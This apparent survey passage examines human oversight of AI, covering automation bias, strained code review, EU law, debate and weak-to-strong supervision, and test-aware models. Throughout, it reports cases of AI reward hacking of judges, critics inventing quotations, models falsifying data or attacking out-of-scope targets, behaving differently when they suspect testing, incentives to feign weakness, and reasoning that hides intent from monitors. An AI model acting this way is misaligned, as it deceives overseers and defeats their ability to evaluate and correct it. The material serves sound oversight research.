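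One reason may be that AI answers lack the usual signs of doubt. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary of the research for managers, Shaw points out that AI answers sound confident and rarely come with a warning that the subject is outside the system's area. A human adviser who hesitates gives the listener a reason to check. Participants who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong answers, which is a problem for organisations that have their most enthusiastic users review its work.

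The other two experiments tested what might make people more or less likely to follow wrong advice. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut people's unaided accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent, but hardly changed how often they followed wrong advice after asking for it. They did so 72.3 per cent of the time with the limit and 74.6 per cent without it. Giving people more time therefore doesn't guarantee that they will check the advice.

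Money and feedback worked better. When participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they had been right, they rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time instead of 20.0 per cent. They still followed it more than half the time. The experiment changed the payment and the feedback together, so we can't tell which of them helped. If it was mainly the feedback, the benefits office would struggle to get the same improvement, because a tenant whose claim it wrongly refuses may never complain, and the reviewer who approved the refusal won't learn that it was a mistake.

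The experiments used puzzles, and the participants were not hired to look for errors. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw described the experiments as a clean demonstration of the effect, not a complete map of how people use AI. Professional reviewers might well be more suspicious, particularly if they had seen the system fail.

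### Code review at one company

Companies often deal with the risk by requiring an experienced person to sign off. The Straits Times reports that Amazon requires more senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level ones. How well this works depends on how much the senior engineers have to read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before the changes are merged. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company met the goal in the tenth month, by which time about 90 per cent of pull requests were labelled as AI-authored.

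The total number of pull requests had roughly tripled since early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical pull request had also grown, from 35 lines to 61. Human review changed as follows.

| Human review of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |

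The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. The company filled much of the gap with automated reviewers, which raises the separate question of whether AI systems can supervise one another.

He and colleagues compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, allowing for their size. The AI-authored ones drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to a merge. These are correlations, and the AI-authored changes may have been harder in ways that the data don't capture. Still, the results fit reviewers who had too much to read better than reviewers who had become careless.

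The software did not obviously get worse either. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Some of the company's earlier human review may have been unnecessary. But these measures miss defects that nobody has found yet, as well as code that works now but will be hard to change later. He and colleagues therefore rule out a sudden drop in quality, but not a slow one.

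The company may have made a good trade, but its experience shows how human oversight can shrink while the headline figure looks excellent. That figure, the count of merged pull requests, did not record who had read them. This was one company with generous AI budgets and a public target, so the same shift could be slower elsewhere.

### Permission to continue

A person who runs an AI agent often has to approve its steps while it is still working, whereas a pull request reaches its reviewer as finished work. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this leads to approval fatigue, in which users see so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users are usually also trying to get something done, and every careful check delays it.

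To judge an agent's request properly, the user must know what the agent has done, what it plans to do next and what could go wrong. This information is spread across the agent's written reasoning, its messages to other programs and the files it has changed, and the agent produces it faster than anybody can read it. People therefore take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts are usually sensible, which is probably why people keep using them.

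Mitchell and colleagues also worry about how these approvals are used. The company that supplies the benefits office's agents might treat each approval as a sign of good work and use it to train the next version. If tired reviewers approve short, confident summaries more readily than long ones that mention an odd payslip, training will favour the short summaries. The next reviewer then has less to go on and approves even more. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because the company is measuring approval instead of careful judgement.

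This loop is a hypothesis. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper without a new experiment, and some of its evidence is developers' own accounts of how dull supervision has become. The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that practice and training won't help.

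### What European law asks of overseers

Lawmakers have nevertheless made human oversight a legal safeguard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards can't remove. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the Act expects these overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to intervene in the system and to disregard, override or reverse its output.

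In the benefits office, this would mean that a reviewer knows the agents handle handwritten letters badly, can see why they refused a claim and can reopen it. These demands are sensible, but the one about automation bias is the hardest to meet because, as The Straits Times notes, people tend to trust machines even when warned not to. Mitchell and colleagues object more generally that such rules set out what overseers should be able to do with little attention to whether they realistically can, decision after decision.

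Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the EU has delayed its obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Even then, it won't cover every agent. A system counts as high-risk if it is a product covered by certain other EU laws, or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as the administration of justice or access to education. An agent that selects students for a college could be covered, while one that runs an office vending machine probably wouldn't be. Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act's approach to oversight poorly suits systems meant to work largely without people.

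A legal duty to have a human overseer could even do harm if nobody checks whether the overseer is effective. Gaube and colleagues cite two warnings from Ben Green's 2022 article on policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. People may be unable to provide the oversight in some situations, and their presence may create an illusion of control. A city might then use a system that it would have rejected as too risky without a human reviewer.

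The reviewer may also get the blame. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash's force. If an official has 45 seconds for each refusal and her name is on the letter, she is responsible for a decision she had little chance to make.

### Conditions for good oversight

People do supervise some automated systems well. Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and after some disasters, airlines learned to train them in how its modes work and fail. Airlines also encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then to keep up their skills. Bainbridge's irony is therefore not inevitable, though few office workers can expect as much training as pilots get.

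Gaube and colleagues propose general requirements for good oversight. Overseers must have the relevant information in time, notice the important parts and interpret them correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an effective intervention must be available. For example, a reviewer might correctly spot a wrongful refusal but lack the authority to reverse it without three signatures.

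They also distinguish three increasingly demanding standards for the result. The first is that a person can take over when the system fails. The second is that the person detects the system's errors and overrides them. The third is that the person and the system together do better than either would alone, which requires the person to leave good outputs alone as well as correct bad ones. The reviewers who raise 500 false alarms a day may meet the second standard and still make the office perform worse, if they reverse hundreds of sound decisions. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues as part of the evidence that human overseers can miss inaccurate outputs or fail to intervene effectively.

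Most of these conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven. Shaw and Nave found that time alone didn't make people more selective about the advice they followed, but a combination of payment and feedback did. Explanations seem less helpful than one might expect. In a 2024 personnel selection experiment by Cecil and colleagues, cited by Gaube and colleagues, explanations didn't reduce the harm from incorrect AI advice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend making people record their own view before they see the machine's output, but they also report early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

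Gaube and colleagues also turned their conditions into a template that organisations can fill in, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave the job to the other. The trial tested whether the template was practical, not whether overseers caught more errors after using it. Authority and clear responsibilities are probably necessary for good oversight, but the trial doesn't show how much they improve it.

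The most direct way to handle a large volume of actions is to review only the riskiest. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes that AI should decide low-risk matters alone, work under human supervision on moderate-risk ones and only assist people with high-risk ones. Suppose the city can pick out the riskiest 1,000 of its 10,000 daily actions, and these include 9 of the 10 harmful ones. Checking them takes 50 hours instead of 500. With the same accuracy as before, reviewers catch about 7 harmful actions, compared with 8 when they read everything, and raise about 57 alarms instead of 508.

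The saving depends entirely on how the actions are sorted. Closing a file because the applicant hasn't answered an email looks routine, so it could easily end up among the 9,000 actions that nobody reads. The city would need to check a random sample of those too. It could also look for patterns in the totals, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. A sudden rise in closures among elderly tenants would stand out even if no single closed file looked wrong. But totals only show harm that has already happened, so they are better suited to catching many small errors than one irreversible payment.

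An office can also measure how many errors its reviewers catch instead of assuming that they catch 80 per cent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the agents' outputs. If the office plants 20 bad refusals in a month and reviewers catch 9, it can estimate that they miss about half of such errors, and it has a reason to give them fewer cases or more breaks. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results. But without such a test, the office may struggle to tell a reviewer who reads every file from one who approves everything.

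Gaube and colleagues accept that people may be unable to oversee systems of many interacting agents in real time, even under good conditions. People might instead need to set limits before the agents start work. Somebody still has to know the work well enough to set those limits and recognise when they are wrong. A city that wants people with that knowledge in ten years has to leave some claims to caseworkers now, even if the agents would decide them faster and more cheaply.

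## Can people judge work they could not do themselves?

The reviewers in the benefits office could have decided every claim themselves, given enough time. But they couldn't write the software that calculates the payments, and nobody at the town hall can forecast what a new rent subsidy will do to the city over ten years. If the city asks its AI agents to do this work, somebody still has to judge whether it is good. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker judge reliably supervise a more capable system.

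The problem starts during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind of answer that raters prefer. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, point out that raters can prefer an answer for its length, its persuasiveness or its agreement with their own views, as well as for being correct. A rater who can't tell a sound ten-year forecast from a polished guess will reward both, and the polished guess may be easier to produce.

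*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which a model was trained on competition-style mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its solutions. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in training. The share of correct answers rose at first, then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. The model had started to add comments to its solutions that imitated the judge, and 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such tricks. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system learns to exploit mistakes in the scoring instead of doing the task. Human raters would probably see through fake comments from a judge, but a model could learn to exploit their automation bias instead.

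### Two systems and a judge

The best-known remedy is debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the first system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the second recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument until it reaches something she can check, rather than compare every possible destination.

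Short debates can settle very large questions. Suppose the city wants to know how many of last year's 65,536 decisions were wrong. One system answers 400, and the other disputes this as too low. The first system must then give a figure for each half of the files. The two figures must add up to 400, so if 400 is too low, at least one of them is too low. The second system picks that half, and the first gives a figure for each half of it. After 16 rounds the dispute is about a single file, which a caseworker can read. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

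Their main theoretical result comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge working alone can solve problems in the class P, where the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A judge who checks someone else's answer can handle the class NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to verify. With perfect debaters and enough rounds, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, where the memory needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. One example is finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

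*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that in theory the judge needs to read very little of the debate. The number of bits she must read grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so a problem a thousand times larger may require only a few more bits.

This theory assumes that the judge is an algorithm that always gets the last step right, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. Whether debate works in practice depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which only experiments can test. In their small first experiment, two systems took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a program that saw nothing else of the image. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

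### Arguments too long to check

If computing power is limited, an honest debater can lose even when it knows its opponent's argument is wrong. Suppose a system claims that its new payment software never underpays anyone, and supports this with 1,000 smaller claims about parts of the program. One of them is false, but finding it would take more computing power than either side has. The honest opponent may be sure there is a flaw, perhaps because the same argument would also "prove" something plainly untrue. But the rules require it to say which claim is false, and a guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If it guesses wrong, the judge checks a true claim and the dishonest side wins. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, named this the obfuscated arguments problem after running many debates between people.

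Requiring the system to write out its whole argument in steps that a person can check may not help. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version can be too long for any AI system to produce, even if the system's own calculation was short. Writing out the argument for the payment software would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

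Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change who has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each one is true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the two systems debate that claim until they reach something a person can judge. If the prover can't find a wrong probability, the estimator wins. In the software example, the estimator can give low probabilities to many of the 1,000 claims, and a prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

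The proof guarantees that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using not much more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can win too, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change whether the main claim holds. An argument with 100 independent steps that must all be true is not stable. If each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, the conclusion has about a 90 per cent chance, but if each step has a 99 per cent chance, the conclusion has only about a 37 per cent chance.

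The protocol rejects such arguments even when they are correct. This is safer than accepting wrong ones, but it would leave the city unable to use some true answers. The guarantee still depends on people correctly judging the small claims at the end. The theorems also need checking. Three of the paper's authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint and fixed it by changing the definition of stability.

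### Splitting the work into parts

People can also divide a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this idea, which is called factored cognition. For example, a caseworker who can't read the payment program can still check whether it applied the income limit correctly to one family.

Amplification uses such splitting to train more capable systems. As Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), a person first trains a model to imitate how she does small tasks. She then takes on a larger task, passes parts of it to that model, and trains a new model to imitate the two of them working together. The new model becomes her helper for still larger tasks, and she repeats the process. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a similar idea called recursive reward modelling, in which models that have learned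 to predict human preferences help train increasingly powerful models by giving them feedback.

Splitting doesn't work well when what matters is a property of the whole. Suppose the agents write a housing plan. One official confirms that selling the city's small old flats saves money on repairs, another that the planned family homes meet a real demand, and a third that the building schedule is realistic. All three may be right without noticing that the plan leaves single tenants with nowhere to live.

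*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) documents the same problem in AI systems' solutions to hard science questions. A system might find the right number by bisection, repeatedly halving a range until it closes in on the answer, when the question was meant to test scientific analysis. Every step of the bisection is correct, so a checker that looks for faulty steps finds nothing wrong. Only about 42 per cent of the solutions that such a checker flagged were really shortcuts of this kind. AI judges that looked at the whole method did better, but they tended to miss shortcuts in problems beyond their own ability.

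The person who splits the work also needs to understand it well enough to identify its parts. If she leaves the splitting to the AI system, she has to judge whether the split is complete, which may be almost as hard as judging the original work.

### Learning from a weak teacher

Weak-to-strong training accepts that the judge is poor and asks how much a capable model can learn from it anyway. In the version that Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, researchers let a weak model label examples, train a stronger model on those labels, and compare it with the same strong model trained on correct labels. They measure the result as the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

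performance gap recovered = (result − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

The weak supervisor might be right 60 per cent of the time, while the strong model could reach 80 per cent if trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 70 per cent when trained on the weak supervisor's labels, it has recovered half of the gap, since (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.5.

A strong model can outdo its weak supervisor in this way because it may already have learned much of the task, so the labels mainly show it which task people want done. Random mistakes in the labels then matter less, because no simple rule fits them. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If the supervisor refuses every claim that comes with a handwritten letter, the strong model can learn that rule as easily as the correct ones. A score of 0.5 doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes are random or systematic.

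Anthropic used this problem to test whether AI systems could do research on supervision. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of its researchers spent seven days improving the best existing methods on a pair of small models and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Copies of its model Claude then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that there were nine copies and that the gain disappeared in production. Anthropic says the copies sometimes hacked the scoring in ways the company had not anticipated.

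So a near-perfect score didn't mean that the method would work elsewhere. Researchers also need the correct labels to calculate the score's ceiling, and they wouldn't have those in real supervision, because people with correct labels don't need a weak supervisor.

### What happens when judges hear a debate

Early experiments on debate often hid information from the judge. In work by Khan and colleagues in 2024, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped more. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges in these experiments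 did worse with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Later in 2024, another team led by Zachary Kenton let judges see the same material as the debaters. Debate no longer consistently beat asking the judge for the answer directly, so some of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters quoting the right passage rather than from judges getting better at spotting bad arguments.

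*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a judge who can already see everything. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no clear difference. There, the critic was hardly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

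This explanation is still a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues say, because it rests on only five pairings. But it is plausible, and it would apply to people too, since an official who just copies a second opinion into her report gains little from it.

Carro and colleagues tested debate on human judges as well as AI models, and collected 507 human decisions. The questions came from ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. A judge who guessed would be right half the time.

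| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly helped the human judges, though they started below chance and finished only a little above it. The weighted votes did better, but they came from a reanalysis of answers that Carro and colleagues had already collected. Letting people discuss the question after the debate added nothing. Judges who were very sure were also right more often. Judgements made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but they made up only about 28 per cent of the total. An office with access to an expert could accept these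 judgements and send the expert the rest.

Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved, Gemma got much worse, and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though its decline could have been chance. How well models judge matters because human time is expensive, and Irving and colleagues already expected that models trained to predict people's verdicts would have to judge most debates.

Human judges can also be talked into the wrong verdict. Liu and colleagues showed 369 people a debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In some versions they rewrote one side's argument to exploit a known bias, for example by adding length, jargon or a logical fallacy. On average this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side was right or wrong. Liu and colleagues had kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict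 of at least one AI judge, so the tricks in an average debate might be less effective. But a system trained against its judges for months would also keep the tricks that work.

### Training with a critic

Experiments that only show debates to judges don't test what happens when systems are trained to win them. Kenton and colleagues trained their model this way on the same mathematics problems where it had learned to imitate the judge. This time the model played both a solver and a critic that tried to convince the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the tricks that had developed without a critic did not appear.

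At its best, the solver trained with a critic got 74.7 per cent of new problems right, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. By the formula for weak-to-strong training, debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between the last two figures. The gain of two percentage points is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. That is more useful, because developers without an answer sheet can't tell when to stop training.

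Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it for winning, and it learned to quibble with the wording of the problem instead. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms until it won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers think debate training will produce systems that exploit the judge's weaknesses unless someone adds such limits.

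With a weaker judge, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply recovered most of the lost accuracy. Elasky and colleagues had found that replies made no measurable difference, but they tested models that had not been trained for debate. Replies may help more when the critic has learned to mislead the judge.

### When the gap gets wider

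These methods may work when the judge is slightly weaker than the system but fail when the system is much stronger. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as that gap grows. They had AI models play four games in which a guard tries to catch or resist a system that is trying to get past it. In one game the guard inspects a program for hidden harmful behaviour, and in another it judges a debate. The third is Mafia, a party game about finding a secret killer, and the fourth is a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a company.

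Engels and colleagues describe ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should win about 10 games out of 11. General ability doesn't help equally in every role, so they fitted separate lines for how much it helps guards and how much it helps their opponents. From these lines they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the guard in general ability. The estimates include chains in which the guard supervises a slightly stronger system, which then supervises the next, wherever such a chain improves the odds.

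| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden behaviour in code | 10.0% |
| Escape role-play | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50 per cent. The estimates generally fall as the gap grows. Longer chains don't remove the problem, because every link has to hold. If each of five links holds 90 per cent of the time, the chain holds 59 per cent of the time.

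These numbers are not the odds for real systems, because the models attacked only when the researchers told them to and the games were simple. The estimate for hidden behaviour in code is also hard to reconcile with the games the models played, in which even the strongest attackers got past the weakest guards barely more than half the time. The differences between games are probably more informative. In the code game, extra ability helped attackers far more than guards. In debate, more able judges did better, while more able debaters did not become noticeably harder to judge. If real tasks vary as much, a city could safely use very capable agents for some work but not for other work, and it couldn't work out which from a single measure of their ability.

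### Tests with an answer sheet

In all the experiments on debate, the researchers already knew the right answers. They knew the culprit in the detective story and the solution to the mathematics problem. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) deals with a more heated subject, COVID-19, but experts had already checked its 121 claims against scientific articles. Researchers have little choice, since they can't count a judge's mistakes without knowing the right answers.

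Still, a question with a known answer may be unusually easy to supervise, because somebody has already found evidence strong enough to settle it and an honest debater can point to that evidence. Kenton and colleagues accept that when a question has no objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a flattering or merely plausible one. The judges in these experiments also mostly lacked knowledge that other people had. A judge who has never read about supersonic aircraft is in a different position from one who faces a question that nobody can answer.

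Researchers have a partial solution called sandwiching. They let non-experts supervise a model with the help of a method such as debate, and then ask experts how well the non-experts did. If people without medical training can use a model to reach the same conclusions as doctors, the method has passed a realistic test. But the test can only cover questions that doctors can answer. Beyond that, people would have to assume that the method keeps working.

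Kenton and colleagues graded only the final answer, so a solver could also get full marks with a faulty argument. That may be acceptable for an arithmetic problem, but it's more worrying if the city wants to know whether the same reasoning will work next year, when interest rates have changed.

### Where checking is easier than doing

Mathematics is the best case for human supervision, because people can turn a proof into something a machine can check. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, presents ten results on long-standing open problems. According to the company's announcement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding the solutions with the model would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's public prices. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help,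 and the model later formalised the results.

Formalising a proof means writing it in a language such as Lean, so that a fairly small program can check every step. People then don't have to follow the proof or trust the system that found it. They only have to check that the formal statement of the theorem matches what mathematicians meant, because the program will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

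OpenAI followed this with a much larger release in October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs that anyone with a laptop can verify. The Next Web reported the company's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors. People have to check those results by reading them, and perhaps only a dozen people could judge some of them. OpenAI had written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of research-level arguments is hard to establish without expert review. If a specialist needed a week for each manuscript, reading all 722 would take one person almost 14 years, and no specialist knows all the fields involved.

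Software is somewhere in between. The city can run the payment program on 10,000 old claims and compare the results with the correct amounts, even if nobody on its staff can program. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try. In the code game of Engels and colleagues, the attacker's program had to pass all the original tests and still give a wrong result for one input the attacker chose. An honest mistake can also pass every test, for example if the program underpays only tenants with two part-time jobs and a lodger.

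A ten-year housing plan is much harder to check, though an AI agent can write one in minutes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites research by Zhu and colleagues which found that human oversight has the most trouble keeping up where tasks are easy to perform and hard to verify. By the time the city knows how rents developed, the officials who approved the plan may have retired. Even then, if rents have risen, the city cannot rerun the decade to find out whether the plan or something else, such as a change in interest rates, was the cause.

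Debate could still improve the decision. A critic might show that the plan uses an outdated population figure or that everyone had forgotten single tenants. But once the factual mistakes are corrected, the two systems may still disagree about what landlords will do in 2034. Irving and colleagues give a similar example of a coin toss, where nobody can usefully debate whether the coin landed heads or tails if it is never revealed.

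The city can make part of the plan easier to check. It could ask the system to forecast next quarter's rents and then check the forecast's accuracy, or it could try the plan in one district first. Both would give officials feedback, although good quarterly forecasts don't prove that a system can forecast ten years ahead, and some effects appear only when the whole city changes. Officials could also prefer plans they can reverse. They would need evidence about the system as well as its plan when they can't test a consequence in time or undo it, especially evidence about whether the system was trying to give its best forecast or the one they were most likely to approve.

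## Can people tell what a system is aiming at?

A system's aim, as used here, is the outcome its actions tend towards across many situations, whether or not the system experiences anything. A test covers only some of those situations, so several aims can fit the same test results. For example, a system that aims to forecast rents accurately and one that aims to please the officials who read its forecasts can give the same answers for years. Their answers differ only when the officials don't want to hear the accurate forecast.

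Suppose the city tests its agents on 1,000 old claims with known answers, and they decide every one correctly. At least three aims would explain the perfect score.

| Possible aim | Claims in the test | New claims whose reviewer misunderstands a rule | New claims that nobody will review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the rules | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Get the reviewer's approval | Correct | Wrong in the way the reviewer expects | Unpredictable |
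| Save money without failing a test | Correct | Refused if the reviewer will accept it | Refused |

The perfect score is evidence that the agents rarely get such claims wrong. If their error rate were 0.3 per cent, they would have only about a 5 per cent chance of deciding 1,000 in a row correctly. But this applies to new claims only if the agents treat them the same way as test claims, which is what the city wants to find out. Testing 10,000 claims wouldn't make that any more certain.

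### Tests that a model can recognise

AI developers already have this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on its flagship model, describes a test designed to resemble ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the last step of each in a simulated workspace. An automated monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. However, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol.

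OpenAI then left out every task where either model's reasoning showed signs of suspicion, and Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than the other model. Written suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unwritten suspicion still might.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI systems for deception, was more cautious. It found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's environments, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how much reasoning the setting allowed. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model being aligned.

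Bad behaviour under test can be just as hard to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation, and Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. These results are consistent with either a model that attacks only targets it has identified as fake or one that attacks real targets. The institute said it didn't yet know how much this recognition influenced Astra's actions and was running more experiments to find out.

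How people use test results also matters. In Mohseni's model, if high capability alone triggers a halt, capable systems can gain by appearing less capable, whether or not they are aligned, so capability tests can stop being informative.

### The reasoning a model writes down

Testers can learn more if they see how a model reached its answer. Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, in a so-called chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that reading this reasoning gives people an unusual opportunity to notice when a model intends to misbehave. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, among others, signed the paper.

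The argument starts from the design of the transformer, the type of model behind nearly all leading AI systems. A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes through a fixed number of layers in one direction. Results from later layers can reach earlier ones only through the text the model has already written, so that text serves as its working memory. If a model can take ten steps of reasoning before it has to write something down, a plan that needs fifty steps in sequence will leave at least four notes along the way.

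People can usually read these notes because models learn from human language. Models also tend to write down reasoning that they could have done without notes. Developers of reasoning models usually reward the final answer without grading the reasoning, so training does less to make the reasoning look acceptable. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote things like "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their training tasks or manipulating data.

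The notes needn't contain everything that led to the answer, though. If an agent can work out without notes that a tired reviewer will approve a short summary, its written reasoning might discuss only the tenant's payslips. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn that harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence of safety on tasks that don't require notes. Asking the model to explain itself afterwards may not help. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) mention earlier research in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually did so.

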